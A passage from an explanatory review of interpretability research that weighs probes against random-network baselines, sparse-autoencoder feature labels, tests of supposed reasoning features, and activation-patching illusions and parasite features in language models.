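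BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. Its activations contain 768 numbers per sentence, and each probe was trained on only 900 sentences, so the test may have missed a real difference. The trained network's advantage over the random ones also tended to grow in the later layers.

The researchers trained probes to identify parts of speech, using 500 sentences. Probes on the trained BERT did better than probes on its random versions only in the middle layers, and by a much smaller margin than they did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, as it did in Hewitt and Liang's untrained network.

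The third task came from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names. Méloux and colleagues repeated this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, keeping its embeddings and randomising the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first, and by the last layer they scored about 25 standard deviations above the random average.

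The random versions differed so little from one another that even a modest improvement in R² would be many standard deviations, so a gap of twenty-five doesn't show that the improvement was large. Random layers also degrade the information they receive. A network that passed on its embeddings unchanged would score 0.45 and easily beat the random versions without computing anything about geography. The trained layers therefore need to score higher than the embeddings as well.

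The results of such comparisons also vary in other fields. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) scored models that analyse electrical recordings of the brain on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one task, a trained model scored 0.836 and a version with random weights scored 0.835. On another task, a different trained model scored 0.767 and its versions with random weights averaged 0.574.

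### What a larger model adds

Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, on the original data of about 40,000 places. The baseline averaged static word vectors for the words in each place name, without running the name through a network. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near a given word. The baseline gave an R² of about 0.5, while Llama-2 reached about 0.88.

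A larger trained network adds a great deal, but Barenholtz found that most of the gain came from putting places in the right country. Someone who was told each place's country and guessed the average location of places there would score about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones. When he left a continent out of the probe's training, predictions for that continent were worse than guessing its average location, for both Llama-2 and the word vectors. These are poor results for something described as a map. Barenholtz concludes that accurate probes can't establish that language models have a model of the world, though he doesn't conclude that they lack one.

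Ordinary word use explains how a list of numbers can contain so much geographic information. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that how often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between them, and shows that this is enough to produce map-like patterns in word vectors. Barenholtz's data also contained subtler patterns, with the names of eastern places closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and those of western places closer to the names of American universities.

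He applied the same baseline to claims about inner states. Other researchers had found patterns for particular emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that never named the emotion. On similar stories, averaged word vectors identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. A story about grief can leave out the word "grief" and still contain related words such as "funeral" and "tears."

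### Why random networks keep so much

A random network scrambles its input the same way every time. The random embedding of "awful" is the same in every review, and it is part of the average whenever the word occurs. The probe learns from its training examples which direction in the activations goes with bad reviews. Similar inputs also tend to produce similar activations, so what a probe learns from some reviews carries over to others.

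*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard type of language model with random weights, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability one. Training preserves this property. The paper also presents a program that reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations at one layer. Anything that follows from the prompt, including the state that contains Dallas, can therefore in principle be recovered from the activations of an untrained network. But recovering it might take as much work as answering the question from scratch, so the theorem doesn't explain why simple linear probes do so well.

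With enough random units, a linear probe can compute functions of the input that the network was never trained to compute. Suppose the input is one number, and each unit replaces negative sums with zero. As the input increases, a unit's activation either stays at zero until some random point and then rises, or falls to zero at some random point and stays there. With suitable weights, a weighted sum of enough of these bent lines can approximate any smooth curve, and training a linear probe means choosing those weights.

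In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated pairs of numbers, disguised them with a fixed random transformation, and fed the result to small networks with varying numbers of units. With about 100 units in the layer, linear probes recovered the original pairs as well from random networks as from trained ones.

Predicting in the opposite direction, from the two numbers to the activations, still distinguished trained networks from random ones. With 1,024 units, the R² was about 0.2 for random networks, 0.78 for trained networks, and 0.99 for networks whose training also penalised large weights. The two numbers therefore explain only a small part of the variation in a random network's activations. Six pretrained image models had more structure than a random network, but far less than the best networks in the simulation. A network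 can represent a property and still have a low backward score, because if it represents hundreds of properties, each can account for only a small share of its activations.

### Othello-GPT

Some claims easily survive comparison with random weights. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, the Othello network mentioned earlier, on lists of moves without ever showing it a board. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so a square's colour can change repeatedly after someone has played there. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

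Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates after the seventh of the network's eight layers:

| Probe | Random weights | Trained on championship games | Trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Nonlinear | 26.2% | 11.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time, so even the random network seemed to contain a good deal of information about the board. Li and colleagues had expected a random network to preserve some information about the moves. Knowing whether anyone has played on a square is enough to tell whether it is occupied. Its colour is much harder to determine, because it depends on which discs later moves turned over.

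The nonlinear probes had the same design in every case, and the games followed the same rules. If the probe or the list of moves had been responsible for the low error rate, the error rate for the random network should have been almost as low. It was 26.2 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the trained network, which is strong evidence that training made the state of the board much easier to read. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the hypothesis on seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and also found support for it.

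The linear probes misled in the other direction. They did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one, and Li and colleagues inferred that any internal representation of the board had no simple linear form. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes linear probes that did find the board, once the researchers represented its state differently. A researcher who had tried only the first linear probes could easily have concluded that the network barely tracked the game.

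### Information that the network does not use

Suppose someone trains a network only to count the words in film reviews. A probe could probably still tell positive reviews from negative ones, since the words leave traces in the activations, but the network wouldn't need that information to count words. It might even pass the randomisation test, if learning to count happened to make the sentiment easier to read. Failing the test doesn't show that a network makes no use of the sentiment, either. A network might take the sentiment straight from its word embeddings and rely on it heavily, without making it any easier to read than a random network would.

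Even when a probe works, it may not identify the activations that matter. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of finding directions in a language model's activations that distinguish three kinds of failure on medical questions. Both sorted the failures correctly about 51 percent of the time, against roughly 35 percent for a random control, but their directions were quite different. The researchers therefore could not tell from the probe's accuracy which direction to change to correct the model.

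The evidence that Othello-GPT uses the information in its activations comes from the experiment described earlier, in which Li and colleagues altered those activations and the network's moves changed accordingly.

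## Do features labelled as reasoning respond to reasoning?

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for, such as the colour of a square on an Othello board. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits a network's activations into thousands of recurring patterns, called features. A person or a language model then labels these features, and some of the labels mention reasoning.

### How to train a sparse autoencoder

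Researchers turned to SAEs because single units are hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units. Each feature has its own direction, a combination of activations across many units, and the features rarely interfere because only a few are active at once.

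An SAE is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder takes a list of activations x and gives each feature in a large dictionary a strength z, which is usually zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction d and adds up the results:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

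The squared distance is small when the SAE rebuilds the activations accurately, and the penalty is small when the SAE uses few features. Researchers choose λ to set the balance between them. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest feature strengths.

Bricken and colleagues turned the 512 units of one layer into 4,096 features. One feature responded to DNA sequences, and when they switched it off, the model became worse at predicting the rest of a sequence. This is good evidence for the label "DNA", but it came from a separate experiment. The loss used to find the features doesn't measure what a feature means or whether the network uses it.

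### How features get their labels

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts per feature. They then gave each label to another copy of the model, along with 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. The label's score is the share of texts that this copy sorted correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

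A wrong label can easily get a high score. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "therefore", but its label is "logical deduction". The label will still predict the feature's activity well, because most texts with "therefore" contain a deduction and most random texts don't. To expose the mistake, the test would need deductions without "therefore", or texts that contain "therefore" but no deduction. The usual test doesn't separate the word from the deduction in this way.

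In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a unit of BERT seemed to stand for one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. They attributed this illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. In a collection of sports reports, for example, the texts that activate a unit most will be about sport, whatever the unit responds to. They found the same illusion with combinations of units, so it can affect SAE features too.

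Bricken and colleagues noticed that many units that seem to have a single meaning, judging only by the examples that activate them most strongly, turn out to have several when people look at weaker examples. The researchers therefore drew examples evenly from the whole range of a feature's activity.

Another remedy is to make new examples from the label. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, did this for image classifiers. One unit had two plausible labels, both based on pictures that activated it strongly. The researchers generated new pictures from each label. The activation rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards".

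### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of each. One version had the weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and a third was randomised in the same way but kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

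They then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and use the labels to judge which marked words in a text really activated the feature. For the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

Some of the labels for the random networks sound quite abstract. One feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", three texts that shared only that string of letters. The language model labelled the feature as nouns for "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

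Random networks have features like this because they process a given word in much the same way each time, and any particular word is rare. A feature for "Stark" is active on few texts, and when active it helps to rebuild the activations. Random weights preserve this pattern. If the activations are z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, multiplying them by a matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂), which has the same strengths, z₁ and z₂, in new directions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that passing data through a random network could even make the data easier to describe with few features. They suggest that the SAE may be correctly describing a random network, which does preserve the identity of words.

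Defenders of SAEs can point out that features for single words are the easiest to label, so a high average score may hide a difference in what the features respond to. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their small model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret these features.

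Heap and colleagues measured the difference with entropy. For each feature, they calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each token in its strongest examples, and then

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore" has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, but in the randomised models it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way.

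High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, because the noise control had the highest entropy. Its features responded to many words, and nobody could predict which. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and had labels that predicted their activity. That combination is better evidence of learning than either measure alone, though a feature that responded only to four synonyms of "therefore" would also have it.

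The difference between trained and random models is clearer in chess than in language. Heap and colleagues cite work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is different because rare words already carry a meaning, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. Researchers can also check whether a chess feature tracks the presence of a knight on a particular square, but they have no comparable list of the reasoning steps in a paragraph.

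### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They began with artificial data, so that they would know which features an SAE should find. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point by adding about 20 of them. Then they trained four SAE designs with room for exactly 3,200 features.

When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43 percent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent. The others recovered almost none but still explained around 67 percent of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the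 directions, so the other designs could have done better. Their results also show that a fairly accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. In one restricted version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixed the texts that would activate each feature.

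Besides the share of variance explained, they measured how well the best single feature could identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language, where guessing scores 0.5. They also tried to edit facts. For example, they copied the strengths of selected features from "Tokyo" to "Paris", hoping that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone. These are the results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma:

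| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Best single feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across both models, training gave a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for the best single feature and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the handicapped versions match the trained ones is therefore too strong. Each comparison also used only three training runs per version, so it could easily have missed a small difference.

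The version that came closest to the fully trained SAE, with an average label score of 0.88 against 0.90, could still learn a lot. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting value and 0.6 with some direction that training has found. A similarity of 0.6 is a close match in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version's encoder was also free to learn which texts should activate each feature, and the label score depends only on that. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

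The editing results on the other two layers tested are hard to use because every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would leave both the country and the language of Paris unchanged.

The tests still have a serious problem, because an SAE with entirely random directions did nearly as well as a trained one at picking out a concept with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary of tens of thousands of features will contain some that correlate with almost any concept by chance. Someone who searches such a dictionary for reasoning should therefore expect to find a feature that seems to match.

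### Selecting features for reasoning

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by running a model on texts that contain step-by-step reasoning and on texts that don't, then selecting the features whose activity differs most. Others build the interpretation into their terminology. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) defines a "reasoning vector" as the direction that corresponds to a basic reasoning behaviour, then applies the term to every direction in the SAE's dictionary. McDermott's advice to give the main loop a neutral name, "G0034", applies here too.

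In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested what the contrast method finds. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- Specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- No spurious triggers: it stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
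- Invariance: its activity stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

The study used six open models, including Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Combining the models with different layers and two collections of reasoning texts gave 22 configurations. One collection contained worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the other contained answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text.

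For each feature, they took its highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. They kept the 100 features with the highest d in each configuration. In the seven combinations of model and layer that they studied most closely, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the features distinguished the two kinds of text.

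The researchers then identified the words that most activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary texts. They put three words at the start, scattered them through the text, replaced existing words with them, or inserted short phrases or words with their usual context. In every configuration, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates became significantly more active.

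That range includes small effects, since Ma and colleagues counted any d of at least 0.2. If the activations followed bell curves, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with inserted words had a higher activation than an ordinary text about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the words did nothing. They also classified each feature by the insertion method that had the strongest effect on it. In the configuration with the lowest total, 45 of the 100 candidates responded, 23 with a large effect (a d of at least 0.8), 6 with a medium one and 16 with a small one. In one with the highest total, 90 responded, 63 with a large effect, 9 with a medium one and 18 with a small one.

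The average effect of inserting words was between 0.52 and 1.47. Adding a few words to an ordinary text often changed a feature's activity about as much as replacing the text with real step-by-step reasoning, so "reasoning" is a poor label for those features.

### The search for counterexamples

Some candidate features hardly responded to inserted words. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these, up to 20 from each of 14 configurations. They showed Gemini 3 Pro the texts and words that activated each feature and asked it to guess what the feature detected. Gemini then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and reworded reasoning texts that had strongly activated the feature.

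A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half the maximum activation seen on the reasoning texts. A reworded text counted against it if the activation fell below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds but stopped early if it found three counterexamples of each kind. It then gave a verdict based on all the evidence.

None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases that people use to open an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". Others responded to formal phrasing such as "We are given" or "The problem asks".

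Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B while it answered difficult questions. This never improved the results. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 percent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 percent for the three features. They describe the effects of steering as "minimal changes or degradations", but the fall to 13.6 percent is large. These falls don't tell us much about the features, because pushing any active part of a network to twice its usual maximum might disrupt the answer. An improvement would also have been ambiguous, because amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then check its work, even if the feature had no other connection to reasoning.

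### Why sparsity favours a cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect these results. Suppose that every reasoning text contains the same cue, such as "wait", and that the rest of the reasoning varies from text to text. They write the activations as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of the cue and g is a random mixture of many other directions. They give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each direction. The penalty λ then has a simple effect: it reduces the size of every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than that to zero.

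Suppose a cue has strength 1, and varied content also has a total strength of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions. Each content direction then has a typical strength of only 0.1, since the squares of 100 such strengths add up to 1. If λ/2 is 0.3, the cue survives with a strength of 0.7, but a content direction survives only when it is more than three times its typical strength, which is rare. A theorem by Ma and colleagues implies that the SAE keeps on average less than 0.3 percent of the content's energy (the sum of the squared strengths). They prove a similar result for TopK designs, which keep only the few strongest features active.

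The calculation is correct, but most of the conclusion comes from the model's assumption that only the cue is common to all reasoning texts. If a network had an internal state that was active whenever it drew an inference, whatever the topic and wording, that state would be as stable as the cue, and the SAE would keep it for the same reason. The theorem explains how an SAE could miss reasoning spread over many directions, but it doesn't show that reasoning is spread out this way. Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

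### Are the criteria too strict?

The criteria are reasonable for a feature with the general label "reasoning". Someone who monitors such a feature wants it to respond when the model reasons in unusual words, but not when an advertisement contains "therefore". The way Ma and colleagues apply the criteria is easier to criticise, because a determined search can find counterexamples to good labels too.

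For comparison, Bricken and colleagues' DNA feature also responds to "5'-", a prefix that usually comes before a DNA sequence but isn't DNA, and it can miss the first few letters of a sequence. Gemini might well have found both kinds of counterexample by writing the prefix with no sequence after it and sequences of only a few letters. "DNA" is still a good label by most standards, because the feature is rarely wrong on ordinary text and the model uses it to predict DNA. If the search rejected this feature too, its results for the 248 candidates would be much less informative. It would help to know how often each candidate is wrong on ordinary text, not just that someone can make it fail.

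Another difficulty is that the tests classify texts, while the claim is about what the network does. A model reading a written proof may only be recognising a familiar style. When a model reads "Let's break down", it may prepare to work something out, even if the text turns out to be a sales pitch. If a feature responded to this preparation, its response would count as a false alarm. This objection is weaker for the reworded texts, because the feature almost stopped responding to them although they kept the reasoning. Even then, the network may not have been reasoning itself.

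The contrast method may also have selected the wrong candidates. General text contains plenty of argument, so the activation of a feature that responded to all reasoning might differ less between the two collections than that of a feature for "wait", and the reasoning feature might miss the top 100 in a dictionary of 16,384. A feature for one specific kind of reasoning step, such as ruling out a case, could be excluded for not being reliably active on reasoning text. The results are therefore good evidence against the labels that the contrast method produces, but weak evidence that no feature in these models responds to reasoning.

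Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning might involve many features, with no single one tracking it. Korznikov and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea by using the best five features for each concept instead of the best one. Trained SAEs still beat the best handicapped version by only 3.0 to 7.9 percent. But they tested concepts like the topic of a news story, and a multi-step process might need far more than five features. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs, so searching combinations for reasoning gives a researcher many more chances to find a match by luck.

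## Can an intervention create a mechanism that is not there?

Probes and sparse autoencoders only read information from a network's activations. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers change the activations and watch the output, as in the Othello experiment. This is better evidence than reading alone, but an intervention can also produce the expected output through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own.

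### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to see how the output changes. A researcher runs the model on a source question, such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Fresno?", and saves the activations at one layer. She then runs the model on the base question, which asks about Dallas instead, but replaces that layer's activations with the saved ones and lets the later layers run as usual. If the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento", something in that layer affects the answer.

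The result doesn't show that the state is what matters. The saved activations contain everything the layer had about the Fresno question, perhaps including "Sacramento". Researchers therefore try to patch a smaller part. Since a network usually spreads information across many units, they patch along a direction v, scaled to length 1. A run's position p along v is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in v. Then

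patched activations = base activations + (p of source − p of base) × v

Everything perpendicular to v keeps its value from the base run.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction uses such patches to test whether a network implements an algorithm. The network counts as implementing it if the two respond alike to matching interventions. For example, the algorithm "find the state, then find its capital" has one intermediate variable, the state. Setting that variable to California while the city is still Dallas makes the algorithm return Sacramento. The matching intervention on the network patches whatever the alignment map assigns to the state.

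Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of matched interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If a researcher patches 200 pairs of questions and the network gives the algorithm's answer for 170 of them, the IIA is 85 percent.

Researchers often find the alignment map with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. DAS rotates the axes of the activation space, patches along one or more of the new axes, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. It repeats this over many pairs of inputs, adjusting the rotation to improve agreement while the network's weights stay fixed. Since the search uses only the outputs, it can settle on any direction that produces the right outputs.

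An intermediate IIA score is hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge whether "(A and B) or C" was true, where A, B and C were simple comparisons. At one point before the end of the computation, DAS found a match for the final answer with an IIA of about 78 percent. The match was good among inputs where "A and B" was false. The answer to those inputs depends only on C, so activations that tracked only C could be mistaken for activations that represented the final answer.

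### An illusion in two dimensions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is −1 for Texan cities and 1 for Californian ones, but no later part of the network uses it. The second would push the answer towards "Sacramento" if it were positive, but it is 0 for every input because the network computes its answers elsewhere. The base run (Dallas) therefore has activations (−1, 0) and the source run (Fresno) has (1, 0).

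Now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The base's position along v is −1/√2 and the source's is 1/√2, so

patched activations = (−1, 0) + (2/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second activation is now 1, and the answer moves towards "Sacramento". Patching only the first activation gives (1, 0), patching only the second leaves (−1, 0), and patching both gives (1, 0). None of these three patches changes the output. A researcher who saw only the diagonal patch would conclude that this layer stores the state and passes it on, but the patch itself connected the two activations, which are unconnected in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

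### The illusion in GPT-2

They found a real case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it completed sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right way to complete "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed the milk to" is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Parts of layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and parts of later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, so it can bypass the components in between.

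One of those components, a block of 3,072 units in layer 8, seemed to contribute little to the task. The block sends only 768 numbers to the rest of the network, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in this block and one in the residual stream. They measured the percentage by which patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, in log-odds. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is what a patch that reverses the order should produce.

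| What they patched | Layer 8 block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream worked almost as well without its disconnected part, which here means the part that the components that copy names cannot read. The direction in the block lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block made the right answer slightly more likely.

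Makelov and colleagues also tried a null model, in which they gave the block random weights. They kept the real block's output and added to it only the change that the patch caused in the random block, so that the rest of the model worked normally. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect than before. By this method, the block would have appeared to pass on the order of the names whatever it had learned. Makelov and colleagues explain this by the block's position. It receives the signal from the residual stream, so some direction in its activations will track the signal, and it can write to the residual stream, so some other direction can produce a similar signal there.

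In a larger version of GPT-2, patches that changed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower behaved the same way. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that apparently doesn't store it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". A layer's activations vary with the inputs, and nothing confines this variation to the dimensions that later layers use. We should therefore expect even a genuine representation to lie partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, and finding such a disconnected part does not make an explanation false.

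Wu and colleagues support this with a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues used as an illustration. It turns an input x into the activations (x, 0, x), then adds twice the second activation to the third, so the output is x again. The third activation carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the whole direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues patch along the first part alone, they get 1.8, which is a fifth of the change, so the test for an illusion seems to reject a genuine direction.

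However, their calculation doesn't scale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as the definition of patching requires. With that correction, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, so the test can't distinguish the two in a network this small. The example is therefore inconclusive, although the general point about disconnected parts still holds.

A deeper objection is that the same activations have more than one correct description. In the two-dimensional case, let s be the sum of the two activations and d the first minus the second. Both s and d track the state, and the second activation equals (s − d)/2. We could then say that the layer contains two real signals that cancel each other in ordinary runs, and that the diagonal patch changes s but not d. This description fits the arithmetic as well as the one with a dormant direction.

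Makelov and colleagues accept that both descriptions are possible and that they have no definition of the true explanation. They still think cancellation is unlikely, because it would have to be almost exact and occur in every such block between a sender and a receiver. The result with random weights is the best reason to agree with them, since training can't have put two cancelling signals into a block that was never trained.

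The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. The patch in the layer 8 block made GPT-2 give the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, and they note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would also reduce the log-odds by about 50 percent. But GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the log-odds by 46.7 percent brings that down to roughly 6 or 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a job, so three with this much influence would together change the answer.

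Wu and colleagues also object that, in the experiment with facts, DAS learned from a single pair of facts at a time. DAS only had to find some way of returning the other answer, which is not evidence of an interesting algorithm. Geiger, one of the critics, co-authored a later version of the original paper, in which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

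When Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment, they got an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the block, so nobody disputes where GPT-2 mainly stores the order of the names. The dispute is about what a successful patch through a dormant direction would establish. It would show that someone could control the network through that layer, but a claim that a network reasons is about what it does when nobody intervenes, and the state (0, 1) never occurs in an ordinary run.

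### Parasite features

The second direction can be active rather than dormant, and it can concern a different concept from the first. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe alignment maps that join a direction separating the inputs to an unrelated direction steering the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

The clearest example is a rule that no English speaker follows. Under this rule, the verb should be "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". A competent language model has a direction that separates men from women, which it needs for choosing "he" or "she", and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, but there is no reason for the two to be connected.

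An intervention can create a mechanism that is not there if its alignment map can stretch the axes as well as rotate them. Suppose the gender coordinate is about −1 for men and 1 for women. The number coordinate is −3 for all these singular subjects, and the model uses a plural verb when that coordinate exceeds 2. The map can multiply the difference in gender between source and base by three and add the result to the number coordinate. Patching from a woman to a man then moves the number coordinate from −3 to 3, and the model continues with "are". Patching between two men whose gender coordinates differ by 0.2 moves it by only 0.6, so the verb stays singular.

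Sutter and colleagues prove that a map of this kind gives a perfect match between network and algorithm under three conditions:

- Some direction separates the two groups of inputs, with a gap between them.
- Pushing the activations far enough along some other direction produces one output, and pushing them far enough the opposite way produces the other.
- Each group is compact enough, compared with the gap, that the map can stretch differences between the groups past the threshold without doing the same to differences within a group.

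The two directions can be unrelated. A second theorem covers maps that only rotate, as in standard DAS. Rotations can't amplify a difference, so the groups have to start further apart.

The proof also assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers without intervention. This roughly holds for addition but not for the rule about men and women, so for that rule the researchers measured how much a patch shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, a map that rotated the axes and then stretched two of them had a strong effect, and plain rotations had a weaker one. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps, shifting the odds by a factor of about 12 at the best layer. A shift of that size may still leave "is" as the more likely verb.

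Researchers had already proved that an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. The maps here were only slightly more flexible than rotations, but they still matched the models to a rule the models don't follow.

### Carrying the one

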